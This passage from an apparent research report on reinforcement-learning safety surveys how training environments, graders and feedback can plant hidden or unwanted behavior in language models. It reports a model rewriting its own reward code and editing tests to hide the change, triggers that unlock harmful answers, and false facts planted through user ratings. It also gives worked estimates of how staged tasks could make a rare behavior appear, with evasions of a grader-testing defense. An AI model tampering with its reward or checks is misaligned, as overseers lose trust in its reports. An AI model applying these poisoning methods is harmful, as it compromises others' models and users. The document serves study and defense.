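Other reinforcement learning results are less favorable to inoculation. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny adapted two of their own tests from that work, so the difference in results may be more likely to come from the models or training environments than from the tests. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) report that Wong and colleagues (2026) found only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

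An environment author can effectively make a model produce a behavior by openly requesting it in the prompt, but the open request may also limit how far the behavior spreads. None of these experiments placed the request in a file or a tool reply, so it is unclear whether a demonstration there would limit the spread in the same way.

### When the behavior stays tied to the hint

A model can retain a behavior that it rarely shows without the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice. Every example began with the prompt about a malicious assistant. On unrelated questions, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training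 prompt.

Some of the 48.1 percent may be simple obedience, because a model without this training may also comply when a prompt tells it to be malicious. Africa and Holmes compare models with and without training on hard-coding, where a program contains the expected test outputs instead of solving the problem. They fine-tuned three models on a mix of hard-coded programs, with a prompt that asked for hard-coding, and proper programs, without that prompt. The table gives the percentage of programs with hard-coded outputs on new problems. "With the prompt" includes close variants of its wording.

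| Model | Before fine-tuning, with the prompt | After fine-tuning, without the prompt | After fine-tuning, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 | 4.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.9 | 5.3 | 80.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 40.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 |

When the same models learned hard-coding without an inoculation prompt, they hard-coded in 87 to 99 percent of programs, so inoculation suppressed the behavior in ordinary use. But the Qwen and OLMo models became about twice as likely as before to hard-code when asked, because fine-tuning had linked the behavior more strongly to the prompt. Gemma had already complied almost every time, so its rate of 80.1 percent doesn't show a new link.

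If a behavior still depends on its hint, the hint is in effect a trigger. An environment author could create one even while trying to change the model's behavior everywhere. In the terms of the first section, the condition under which the behavior appears may be new even if the behavior is not.

The cue does not have to copy the hint exactly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine bad behavior to contexts marked by a special token that the model had never seen. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that unsafe behavior belonged to those contexts. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with the token in the prompt.

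Without the token, the model trained on documents about a mix of unsafe behaviors gave risky advice in 21 percent of answers, compared with 49 percent for a baseline not trained on them. On other kinds of questions, misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the baseline. But prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompt brought back more of the misalignment, even without the token. The method also worked less well than ordinary inoculation prompting, and the results did not reliably hold for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

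The similarity in wording between a test prompt and the training prompt only roughly predicts whether the test prompt will bring a behavior back. In an example from Tan and colleagues, "You write secure code" brought back misalignment in a model whose training prompt had called it a malicious assistant. Kwon and colleagues therefore took the model's internal activations just before it answered under each test prompt and measured how close they were to the average for the training examples.

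The behavior returned more often when the activations were closer. For misalignment, the rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For the habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations, but −0.24 and −0.19 for textual similarity. Kwon and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether they cause the behavior, so these results show only an association.

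A developer who reads the environment can test the trained model with the hints it contains, and should run the same test on the starting model, which may show the behavior simply by obeying the hints. Testing without the hints is not enough, because the inoculated models looked nearly normal without them. Testing only prompts that resemble the hints could also miss some of the cues that trigger the behavior.

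Removing access to the cue doesn't remove the behavior either. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a newly trained token, then deleted the token before deployment so that no user could type it. In Qwen, hard-coding under the English prompt fell to 29.7 percent, close to the rate before fine-tuning. But on tasks with harmful advice, an attacker with access to the weights could find strings that partly restored the behavior in Gemma and OLMo, though not in Qwen.

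### Why results from supervised training may not hold for reward

The detailed measurements by Tan, Kwon, Africa and their colleagues and the figures above from O'Brien and colleagues all come from supervised fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their method can also reduce misalignment in reinforcement learning. But in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so a hint plays a different role.

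In supervised training, the dataset contains the behavior whether or not a prompt asks for it, so adding a prompt changes only the context in which the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also changes what the model does, and therefore which outputs the update can strengthen. Jose and Stastny note that an inoculation prompt can make a model learn to cheat faster. Without any hint, the model might never discover the cheat in the same training run, so inoculation would have nothing to suppress.

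Supervised training also keeps pushing an output's probability toward 100 percent for as long as the developer continues, whereas GRPO's training signal disappears once every attempt succeeds. Jose and Stastny give this as the reason that misalignment stopped rising once their models cheated in nearly every attempt. A hinted behavior could therefore become common with the hint and then stop developing before much of it carries over to prompts without the hint.

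If some of the other tasks reward the same behavior without a hint, a small amount of carryover may be enough for reward to reinforce the behavior there, as in the invented library example in the theory section. Qu and colleagues' half-and-half mix allowed this to happen.

If only hinted tasks reward the behavior, the reward doesn't favor it on other tasks, and any carryover to them depends on the model's shared weights. To measure that carryover, researchers would have to train a model only on hinted tasks, without modifying the update, and then compare how often it shows the behavior on the same tasks with and without the hint.

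## Experiments with staged tasks

A sequence of tasks, which researchers call a curriculum, can approach the target behavior gradually, whereas a hint has to bring it out in one step. The first task rewards a behavior that the model already shows fairly often. Training makes this behavior more common and, through the shared weights, may also raise the probability of a related behavior that the model almost never showed before. The next task rewards that related behavior, and so on until the model reaches the target.

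A sparse reward is enough at every stage, as long as the model samples the behavior that stage rewards. But the whole sequence can stall if moving from one stage to the next even once requires behavior the model very rarely samples, as can also happen with partial credit.

### From flattery to rewriting the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test with unwanted behavior in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The model could earn reward first by agreeing with a user's political views, then by praising poor work, and then by altering a checklist to hide an unfinished task. In the final test, it had access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the program that computed its reward.

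The model rewrote that program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14 percent. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. A control model that had not gone through the sequence never rewrote the program in 100,000 attempts, so with 95 percent confidence its rate was below 0.003 percent. The sequence therefore raised the rate at least roughly 45-fold.

Denison and colleagues never rewarded the final behavior, tampering, so all of the increase came from training on the earlier tasks. At a rate of 0.14 percent, about one in 90 groups of eight rollouts would contain an instance. A further stage could have strengthened the behavior by rewarding those instances, but the experiment did not include one. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training did not prevent it.

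The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because language models have changed a lot since 2024. Later work also suggests that unwanted behavior can spread without a gradual sequence of tasks, as when Jose and Stastny rewarded hinted cheating on a single set of programming tasks.

### Combining skills that the model already has

Staging is easier to measure when the target combines known skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, for example by reordering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model answered questions with the function's definition in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definition removed from the prompt.

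In the second stage, the model saw only nested names, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and earned a reward for the correct final string. The researchers used one set of functions for this training and tested the model on combinations of the others. The table gives its accuracy on those combinations in percent.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
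| Reward on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Repeated fine-tuning on correct answers to pairs | 15 | 2.6 at most |

The model learned to combine functions when it was rewarded on pairs, but not when it was rewarded on single functions. The ability extended to longer chains that the training never included, and accuracy on chains of four functions rose from 1 to 15 percent. This increase raises the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success from 8 to 73 percent. Training on pairs therefore made successes on four-function problems frequent enough for a sparse reward to reinforce.

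The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string problems raised accuracy on harder Countdown puzzles to 35 percent, provided the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that reward teaches new skills. However, the grader gave credit only for correct answers, so the model must have solved some pairs by chance before it could learn from them. In the terms of this report's first section, the new combination began as a rare output. The prompt also stated which functions to combine and in what order, and someone who wants to hide a behavior would rather not state it in the prompt.

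Results from other studies differ on when this works. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but models rarely solved problems that needed both. This matches the single-function result above. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It solved 60 to 70 percent of problems with unseen combinations of features, up from almost none, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new type of motion.

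*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition with chains of arithmetic problems. Reward on chains of three to five parts helped only if supervised fine-tuning had included examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had every individual skill. The study describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, the shortest combination, while this training skipped pairs and started at three parts.

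Ma and Anand (2026) are more skeptical in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their program-writing experiments, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine operations but did not extend it to deeper combinations. Models learned to combine operations from a handful of supervised examples that they could not solve by a shortcut, but not from ten times as many examples with shortcuts.

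### When a skill or a first success is missing

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguished two possible obstacles, that the model may lack a component skill or that it may have all the skills but never combine them. (This is a different Qu from the one who led the work on *POPE*.) The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping around to 0. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

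Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on both operations, and also gave some versions 100 or 300 worked combinations. Every version then went through 150 GRPO updates, in three runs with different random seeds. The grader rewarded only solutions in which every intermediate string was correct. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved in a single attempt before and after these updates.

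| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

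Reward had no effect without G. The two Qwen models performed both F and G perfectly in isolation, but they still learned nothing from reward on combinations. The same reward worked once a few hundred examples had led to occasional complete solutions.

Gemma was an exception. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before reinforcement learning, yet reward raised its success rate to 47.6 percent. Qu later found that, of the 2,000 training problems, Gemma had solved six at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate on the training problems was about one in 21,000. A developer who relied on the 9,600 failures would have wrongly concluded that reward had nothing to strengthen.

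Tests of component skills can also mislead. The models that learned F alone and then saw 300 combinations had used G only inside those combinations. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that fails at one part alone will also fail at the combination.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used questions about invented people to test how missing skills affect reinforcement learning. A question might require the model to find the name of a magazine's new editor in the prompt and recall the occupation of that editor's business partner from training. After supervised fine-tuning on each skill separately, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered between 24 and 35 percent of questions that required both, depending on how unfamiliar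 they were. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 such questions nearly doubled its accuracy. Models with only one of the two skills gained much less.

Some other versions had learned directly from combined examples and started at a similar accuracy, but reward hardly improved them. When the two skills had been taught separately, the model trained with reward outperformed its starting model even at 512 attempts per question. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a new strategy. But the starting model already answered at least 24 percent of the combined questions in a single attempt, so training more likely made an existing strategy work on more questions.

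### Starting near the end of a solution

A curriculum can also keep the task the same and change where the model starts. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cuts a correct solution at several points. The model first starts near the end and has to supply only the last steps. Once it can do that, training moves the start further back, until the model solves the whole task from the beginning. At each stage, the model has already learned most of the remaining steps, so it needs to discover only a short new part.

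If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, while an attempt that starts at the last step succeeds half the time. The final stage also addresses behavior that still depends on a hint, because the model then practices, and can earn reward, without the partial solution.

The idea came from robotics. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found new starting positions by taking short random walks from positions where the robot sometimes succeeded but still needed practice. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that act over many turns. It moves the start back by a fixed number of steps whenever the model succeeds reliably enough from the current start. A later phase adds situations from the model's own rollouts, which may differ from those in the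 recorded solution.

All of these methods need a worked solution or a known end state, and training software that decides when to move the starting point. An environment author can supply a task with most of the work already done, but normally doesn't run the training software.

### What an environment author can stage

Developers usually shuffle tasks from many sources and set the mix themselves, so an author cannot count on one task coming before another. The author would have to build the stages into the environment.

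The best-supported approach is to include tasks with a range of difficulties. Since a hard task has no effect under GRPO until some attempts succeed, a model trained on a shuffled mix can learn the easy tasks first and the hard ones later without anyone arranging the order. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones.

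Experiments with ordinary skills show that mixtures of tasks can work. Yuan and colleagues mixed single functions and pairs in equal parts and still saw improvement on longer chains. Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier puzzles let a model learn a version it had never solved. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4 percent of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent when trained on the original problems.

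Staged tasks could greatly increase the chance that training produces a rare behavior. Suppose a behavior has a starting probability of one in 100 million, and an author's tasks receive 41,000 rollouts, as in the earlier example. Training on the target alone would produce 0.0004 successes on average. If the author divides the rollouts among four levels, and mastering each level raises the success rate on the next to 1 percent, each level gets about 10,000 rollouts, and the first success takes about 100. These numbers are invented, and finding such levels for a particular behavior may be the hardest part.

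The developer's filters can also delete the target task before training begins. A filter like the one in *KARL* would do this, because it removed questions that the starting model always failed. The easier levels would remain, and anyone who reads them could notice what they reward, or could mistake each one for careless grading. The early tasks in Denison and colleagues' sequence, for example, rewarded flattery, which many graders might reward by accident.

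Stages inside a single episode are more limited. The weights don't change until the episode ends, so finishing one step can make the next more likely only by changing what the model sees. Partial credit can then make the earlier steps more likely in future episodes. In experiments by Clay and colleagues, this worked when the model already produced the target behavior occasionally, but never when its measured starting rate was zero.

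An environment could also adapt to the model's performance. The environments in *RLVE* do this for ordinary skills, raising the difficulty of their problems as the model improves. The developer runs the adaptive system in that case, whereas an outside author's code would need a record of earlier episodes to adapt. A developer can remove that record by resetting the environment between episodes.

None of these experiments used a mixture, a multi-step episode or adaptive code to plant a concealed behavior. Denison and colleagues used unwanted behavior, but they controlled the order of the tasks. It is therefore reasonable to expect that an author could teach a concealed behavior in stages, using tasks of varying difficulty, but this is conjecture, and the case for adaptive code is even weaker.

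### Exploration methods that developers adopt

Developers also want models to explore more widely, so that the models can solve problems that currently earn no reward. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) changes the training objective from the average score of one attempt to the best score among k attempts. The method considers every subset of k attempts from a larger group and credits each attempt only for how much it raises the best score in its subset.

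With a reward of 1 or 0, a success counts only in subsets where all the others failed. If c of n rollouts succeed, the credit for each success is

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C again counts the ways to choose a subset. The table compares this with ordinary training, in which the credit is the reward minus the average of the other rollouts' rewards. It uses groups of 16, as in the experiments, and sets the credit for a lone success to 100.

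| Successes among 16 rollouts | Ordinary credit per success | Credit per success with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 53 |
| 4 | 80 | 12 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.1 |

The new objective concentrates learning on problems that the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it solves half the time. This also keeps the model's attempts more varied. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract grid puzzles, the objective had a large effect on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. All figures are percentages.

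| Objective | Training puzzles solved at least once | Test puzzles, one attempt | Test puzzles, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (ordinary) | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

The share of training puzzles solved at least once is the most important measure here, because it shows how many puzzles produced a success that the reward could strengthen. On mathematics tasks, which were easier, training the same model with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised success within 16 attempts from 42.6 to 48.4 percent but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2 to 20.7 percent. Walder and Karkhanis avoided this drop in accuracy by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1.

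The representation-based bonus described in the theory section rewards unusual outputs directly. Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this bonus and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the same model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. With many attempts, it also did at least as well as the starting model, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse.

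They then measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained models' answers. Ordinary GRPO shifted answers toward those the starting model was already likely to produce, while the bonus shifted them toward less likely ones. In a separate test that selected varied answers without any training, stronger models benefited more, and some weak models did worse than with random selection.

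Both methods expand the range of behaviors a planted reward can teach, because they apply to any behavior the grader scores highly. A bonus for unusual outputs makes the model try more kinds of behavior, including, more likely, one that a hidden rule in the grader rewards. The best-of-k objective cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears, but it favors rare successes when they occur. Switching from k = 8 to k = 1 could then make the behavior common, just as it does for rare correct solutions.

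Neither study tested a planted reward, so the measured gains apply only to behavior the developers wanted. Tuyls and colleagues do not settle how, on tasks where no program can check the result, to encourage exploration without also encouraging reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways the developer did not intend. A developer who adopts such a method should repeat any check of how often a harmful behavior appears, because the exploration bonus changes what the model tries, and a rate measured with ordinary sampling from the starting model may then be too low.

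## Poisoning studies: triggers, false facts and covert goals

Most of the experiments described so far studied behavior that developers want, or unwanted behavior that nobody was trying to hide. Poisoning studies deliberately plant harmful behavior. In a poisoning attack, someone adds harmful material to the tasks, data or feedback that a developer uses for training. Researchers call the planted behavior a backdoor if it appears only in response to a trigger.

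Many published backdoors in language models come from supervised training, where the attacker writes the harmful outputs. An attacker who controls only prompts and rewards has to get the model to produce those outputs itself.

### A trigger for harmful answers

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed program checks each answer. The attacker adds about 200 tasks to the training set and does not change the grader.

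Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and the trigger text ties the two together. A model that complies and solves the problem earns full reward, while one that refuses the request also stops before solving the problem and earns nothing. The grader checks only the solution to the problem, so a developer who read its code would find nothing wrong.

Guo and colleagues trained five models with GRPO on mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on mathematics.

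| Training tasks | Harmful answers with the trigger | Safety score without the trigger | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 35.0 | 61.1 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 15.6 | 33.5 | 64.7 |
| 200 poisoned | 66.5 | 34.6 | 60.4 |
| Both | 67.1 | 33.2 | 65.0 |

Ordinary training raised the rate of harmful answers by only 1.7 points, so the poisoned tasks caused nearly all of the increase. They had almost the same effect alone as among 8,000 other tasks. With other amounts of training data, too, the result depended on the number of poisoned tasks and hardly at all on their share of the total.

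This differs from the results in *POPE*, where adding easy problems greatly slowed learning on hard ones. A likely reason is that the hard problems started at a success rate of about half a percent, while harmful answers were already fairly common with the trigger, so reward could reinforce those answers from the first steps.

The abstract somewhat overstates the effect when it reports that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73 percent. After mixed training, the rate of harmful answers with the trigger averaged 69.0 percent across all five models and three kinds of tasks, with a range of 60.5 to 76.3 percent. The average increase over the starting models was 55 percentage points. The abstract also gives the share of poisoned data as less than 2 percent, but 200 poisoned tasks mixed with 8,000 mathematics problems make up 2.4 percent.

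### How the harmful answers came to be sampled

Before training any model, Guo and colleagues sampled many answers to harmful requests and found that harmful answers appeared more often as they made more attempts. Safety training had made these answers rare but had not removed them. Adding the trigger text made them more common, even in a model that had never been trained on it. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three standard test sets.

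| Test set | Before training, no trigger | Before training, with the trigger | After poisoned training, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 59.0 |
| HarmBench | 23.0 | 31.0 | 64.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 16.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |

The trigger was therefore also a hint. At a rate of 2 percent, a group of eight rollouts contains a harmful answer 15 percent of the time, and at 18 percent it does so 80 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues used groups of eight and went through the data five times, which gives

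200 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 rollouts

on the poisoned tasks. If the rate on those tasks was also 18 percent at the start, more than 1,400 of these rollouts would have contained a harmful answer even without any learning. A behavior with a starting probability of one in a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing even once.

In the terms of the first section, training added a new condition to existing content. The models could already write the harmful answers, and training made those answers likely when the trigger was present. The link to the trigger was not entirely new either, because the trigger text had a smaller effect before training.

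The need to bring out the behavior also makes the attack harder to hide. In supervised poisoning, the trigger can be a short, meaningless string because the attacker supplies the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the trigger also has to get the model to produce a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers are long instructions, which are easier for a developer to detect, and that the method so far works only for bypassing refusals. The trained model behaves almost normally without the trigger, but anyone who reads one of the poisoned tasks can see the harmful request.

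The choice of tasks also mattered. When Guo and colleagues stopped favoring tasks on which rewards varied, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 64.5 to 47.8 percent, as expected from the GRPO formula.

### The same backdoor from supervised training

Guo and colleagues also planted the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, which needed only about 50 examples to produce a similar rate of harmful answers. The table compares the methods, with results in percent. "Other tests" are AgentHarm (harmful tool use) and RedCode-G (harmful code).

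| Training | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers on other tests | Safety score without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.7 | 33.6 |
| Supervised, 50 examples | 67.4 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| Supervised, 200 examples | 78.8 | 38.9 | 25.5 |
| Reward, 200 tasks | 68.9 | 81.9 | 32.1 |

Supervised training was more efficient than training with reward, but its effect generalized less beyond the training examples and it did more damage to ordinary safety. Two backdoor defenses also worked much better against it. They reduced the rate of harmful answers to 23.5–28.5 percent after supervised training with 200 examples, but only to 57.0–61.0 percent after training with reward.

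Guo and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that supervised training makes the model memorize particular answers, while reward strengthens the varied harmful answers the model finds for itself. If they are right, being limited to the model's own outputs has an advantage for an attacker, because those outputs already fit the way the model behaves. *POPE* provides some support, since its model also learned less from fine-tuning on human solutions than from reward.

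The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Guo and colleagues say this comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model, but they give a starting rate of 13.9 percent, which they report elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model. The rate they report for the smaller model is 12.1 percent.

### When the customer supplies the grader

Some companies now train models on environments that their customers provide. The customer supplies the tasks and computes the rewards, while the company generates the rollouts and updates the model. An environment author and a developer divide control in the same way. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tested how a customer could abuse this arrangement on Tinker, a commercial training service.

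The attack used harmful requests and a reward model that scored more harmful answers higher. Such an attack can reportedly cost as little as 20 dollars. The table shows the average harmfulness score for GPT-OSS-20B, a publicly available model, as rated by another language model.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
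| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The model already routinely answered harmless requests, and training extended this behavior to requests it had previously refused, rather than creating a new behavior. Its starting scores on two of the tests were very low, but the training requests came from BeaverTails, where its starting score was higher. The reward model also rated answers by degree, so one refusal could score slightly higher than another and provide a signal even when no answer in a group was openly harmful.

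The planted behavior had no trigger, so anyone who sent the model a harmful request could notice it. The experiment shows what an author can teach a model with ordinary access to the tasks and the grader when the behavior does not need to stay hidden.

Huang and colleagues also propose a defense in which the company mixes openly harmful answers from a separate model with the trained model's answers and sends them all to the customer's grader. If the harmful answers receive a higher average reward, the company turns the reward into a penalty. This test can expose a bad grader before the trained model has produced the behavior, so it does not depend on exploration.

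An attacker could respond by giving zero reward to answers that score suspiciously well. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the attack escaped detection in at most about 30 percent of cases. It also degraded the reward signal, because it misclassified some of the trained model's harmful answers as test answers and gave them zero too.

The defense works only if the company knows what kind of answer to send the grader. A grader that secretly favors one vendor's library would pass a test made up of harmful answers.

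### False facts from user feedback

Developers also train models on ratings from ordinary users. A user can choose the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one user could plant false facts through these prompts and ratings.

The user's prompt contains a true statement and a false one, and leads the model to repeat one at random. The user then gives the false statement a positive rating. The prompt supplies the false claim, so the model does not need to invent it. In tests of this step, Zephyr-7B repeated the false statement in 68 percent of attempts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 47 percent and GPT-5 in 43 percent. Hillel and colleagues aim for a rate near one half because a model that always gave the false answer would have little left to learn.

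Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which, unlike the policy-gradient methods in the rest of this report, trains on a fixed collection of rated answers. A policy-gradient run stops strengthening a behavior if the model stops sampling it, but KTO keeps training on the stored answer, so a single positive rating can have an effect in every pass through the data. To simulate the attack, the researchers built a collection of true and false answers with the ratings an attacker would give.

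Hillel and colleagues first planted facts about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag". After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, Zephyr chose the false statement in 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent. But when they asked what a wag is without giving choices, the model answered as it had before training. False claims appeared in free answers only when they used 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and the rate was then 16 percent.

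A multiple-choice question includes the false statement, so the model only has to choose it. In a free answer, the model has to produce the claim without seeing it, and the attack mostly failed to make it do so.

A control experiment helps to explain the failure. Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data as answers to the plain question, which an ordinary user cannot do. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model gave the false answer to 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and in 93 percent of free answers. So the model could learn the fact from this kind of training, but it had difficulty carrying the answer over from prompts that contained it to prompts that did not. The same difficulty limits hints in an environment. Adding the plain question to the end of the attack prompt raised the rate of false multiple-choice answers from 51 to 65 percent.

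False financial news produced a similar pattern. The share of false choices rose from 34 to 80.7 percent, but free-form answers changed only with much more poisoned data. As in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the training data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time.

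Insecure code was much easier to plant. The target was a program that contacts a web service with a standard security check switched off. After training with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the insecure version in 53 percent of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60 percent of its own solutions. The model could already write code that switches off the check, so training only had to make such code more common.

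Hillel and colleagues conclude that replacing existing knowledge with a new concept is harder than shifting the model toward something it has already learned. This fits the exploration limit, but the claim about the wag also has to displace a competing answer, that no such animal exists. The insecure program does what the user asked for, so nothing in the request conflicts with it. The experiment does not separate the effect of this competition from that of familiarity.

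The results also depend on the algorithm. With DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the invented facts reached 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11 percent is far below KTO's 65 percent.

None of these behaviors had a trigger. A false claim about an invented animal could go unnoticed because few people would ask about it, while a developer could find the insecure code by testing the model on ordinary programming requests.

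### Agents that explore from scratch

Research on backdoors in reinforcement learning began with agents that play games or control vehicles and robots. These agents usually start untrained and choose from a small set of actions. An untrained agent with six possible actions takes each about one time in six, so reward can strengthen any of them almost immediately.

In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker marks some of the situations the agent sees with a trigger and changes the rewards there. Earlier attacks gave a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that this can fail, because another action may lead to later rewards that outweigh the bonus. They therefore use

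reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV

where V is the expected value of the rewards that follow and γ is the discount that the agent applies to later rewards. The subtraction cancels everything that happens afterward, so only the target action pays.

The experiments covered two video games, three driving tasks and a Bitcoin trading simulation. In all six, the trained agents took the target action 100 percent of the time when the trigger was present. An earlier attack reached only 57.2 percent on one of the driving tasks. Without the trigger, the agents performed at least 96.5 percent as well as agents trained without the attack. But the attacker must change rewards after each episode and before the update, which requires access to the developer's training system that an environment author doesn't have.

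The exploration limit also applies when the target is a sequence of actions. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies only a ready-made opponent for an agent to practice against. During a game, the opponent sometimes plays a sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. If the agent then happens to make exactly the moves the attacker wants, the opponent deliberately plays badly for a while, so the agent collects extra reward. Otherwise, the opponent goes back to playing to win.

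The opponent can't reward the sequence until the agent has performed it. An agent choosing at random among six actions would perform a three-move sequence after one trigger in 216, and a ten-move sequence after one in about 60 million. At its best, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with about 3 percent of the training data corrupted, and triggering it cut the agent's returns by about 80 percent. The attacker neither saw nor changed the agent's rewards, because the agent's normal reward for winning reinforced the sequence.

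### A simulator that makes other actions fail

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker whose position is closer to that of an environment author. The attacker writes the simulator in which an agent trains. The simulator receives the agent's actions and returns the next state, while the developer computes the rewards separately.

The attack, called Daze, works because acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any useful task. When the trigger appears and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions for a while, which lowers its normal rewards. If the agent does take the target action, the simulator carries out the action the agent would have chosen without the trigger, so the agent loses no reward.

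The argument starts from the inequality

highest Q(s, a) over all actions a ≥ average Q(s, a′) over random actions a′

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after action a in situation s. Some action is always at least as good as the average. If random behavior is never part of the best strategy, avoiding the random phase is worth more than ignoring the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove under this assumption that the best strategy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. It also performs the original task as well as possible.

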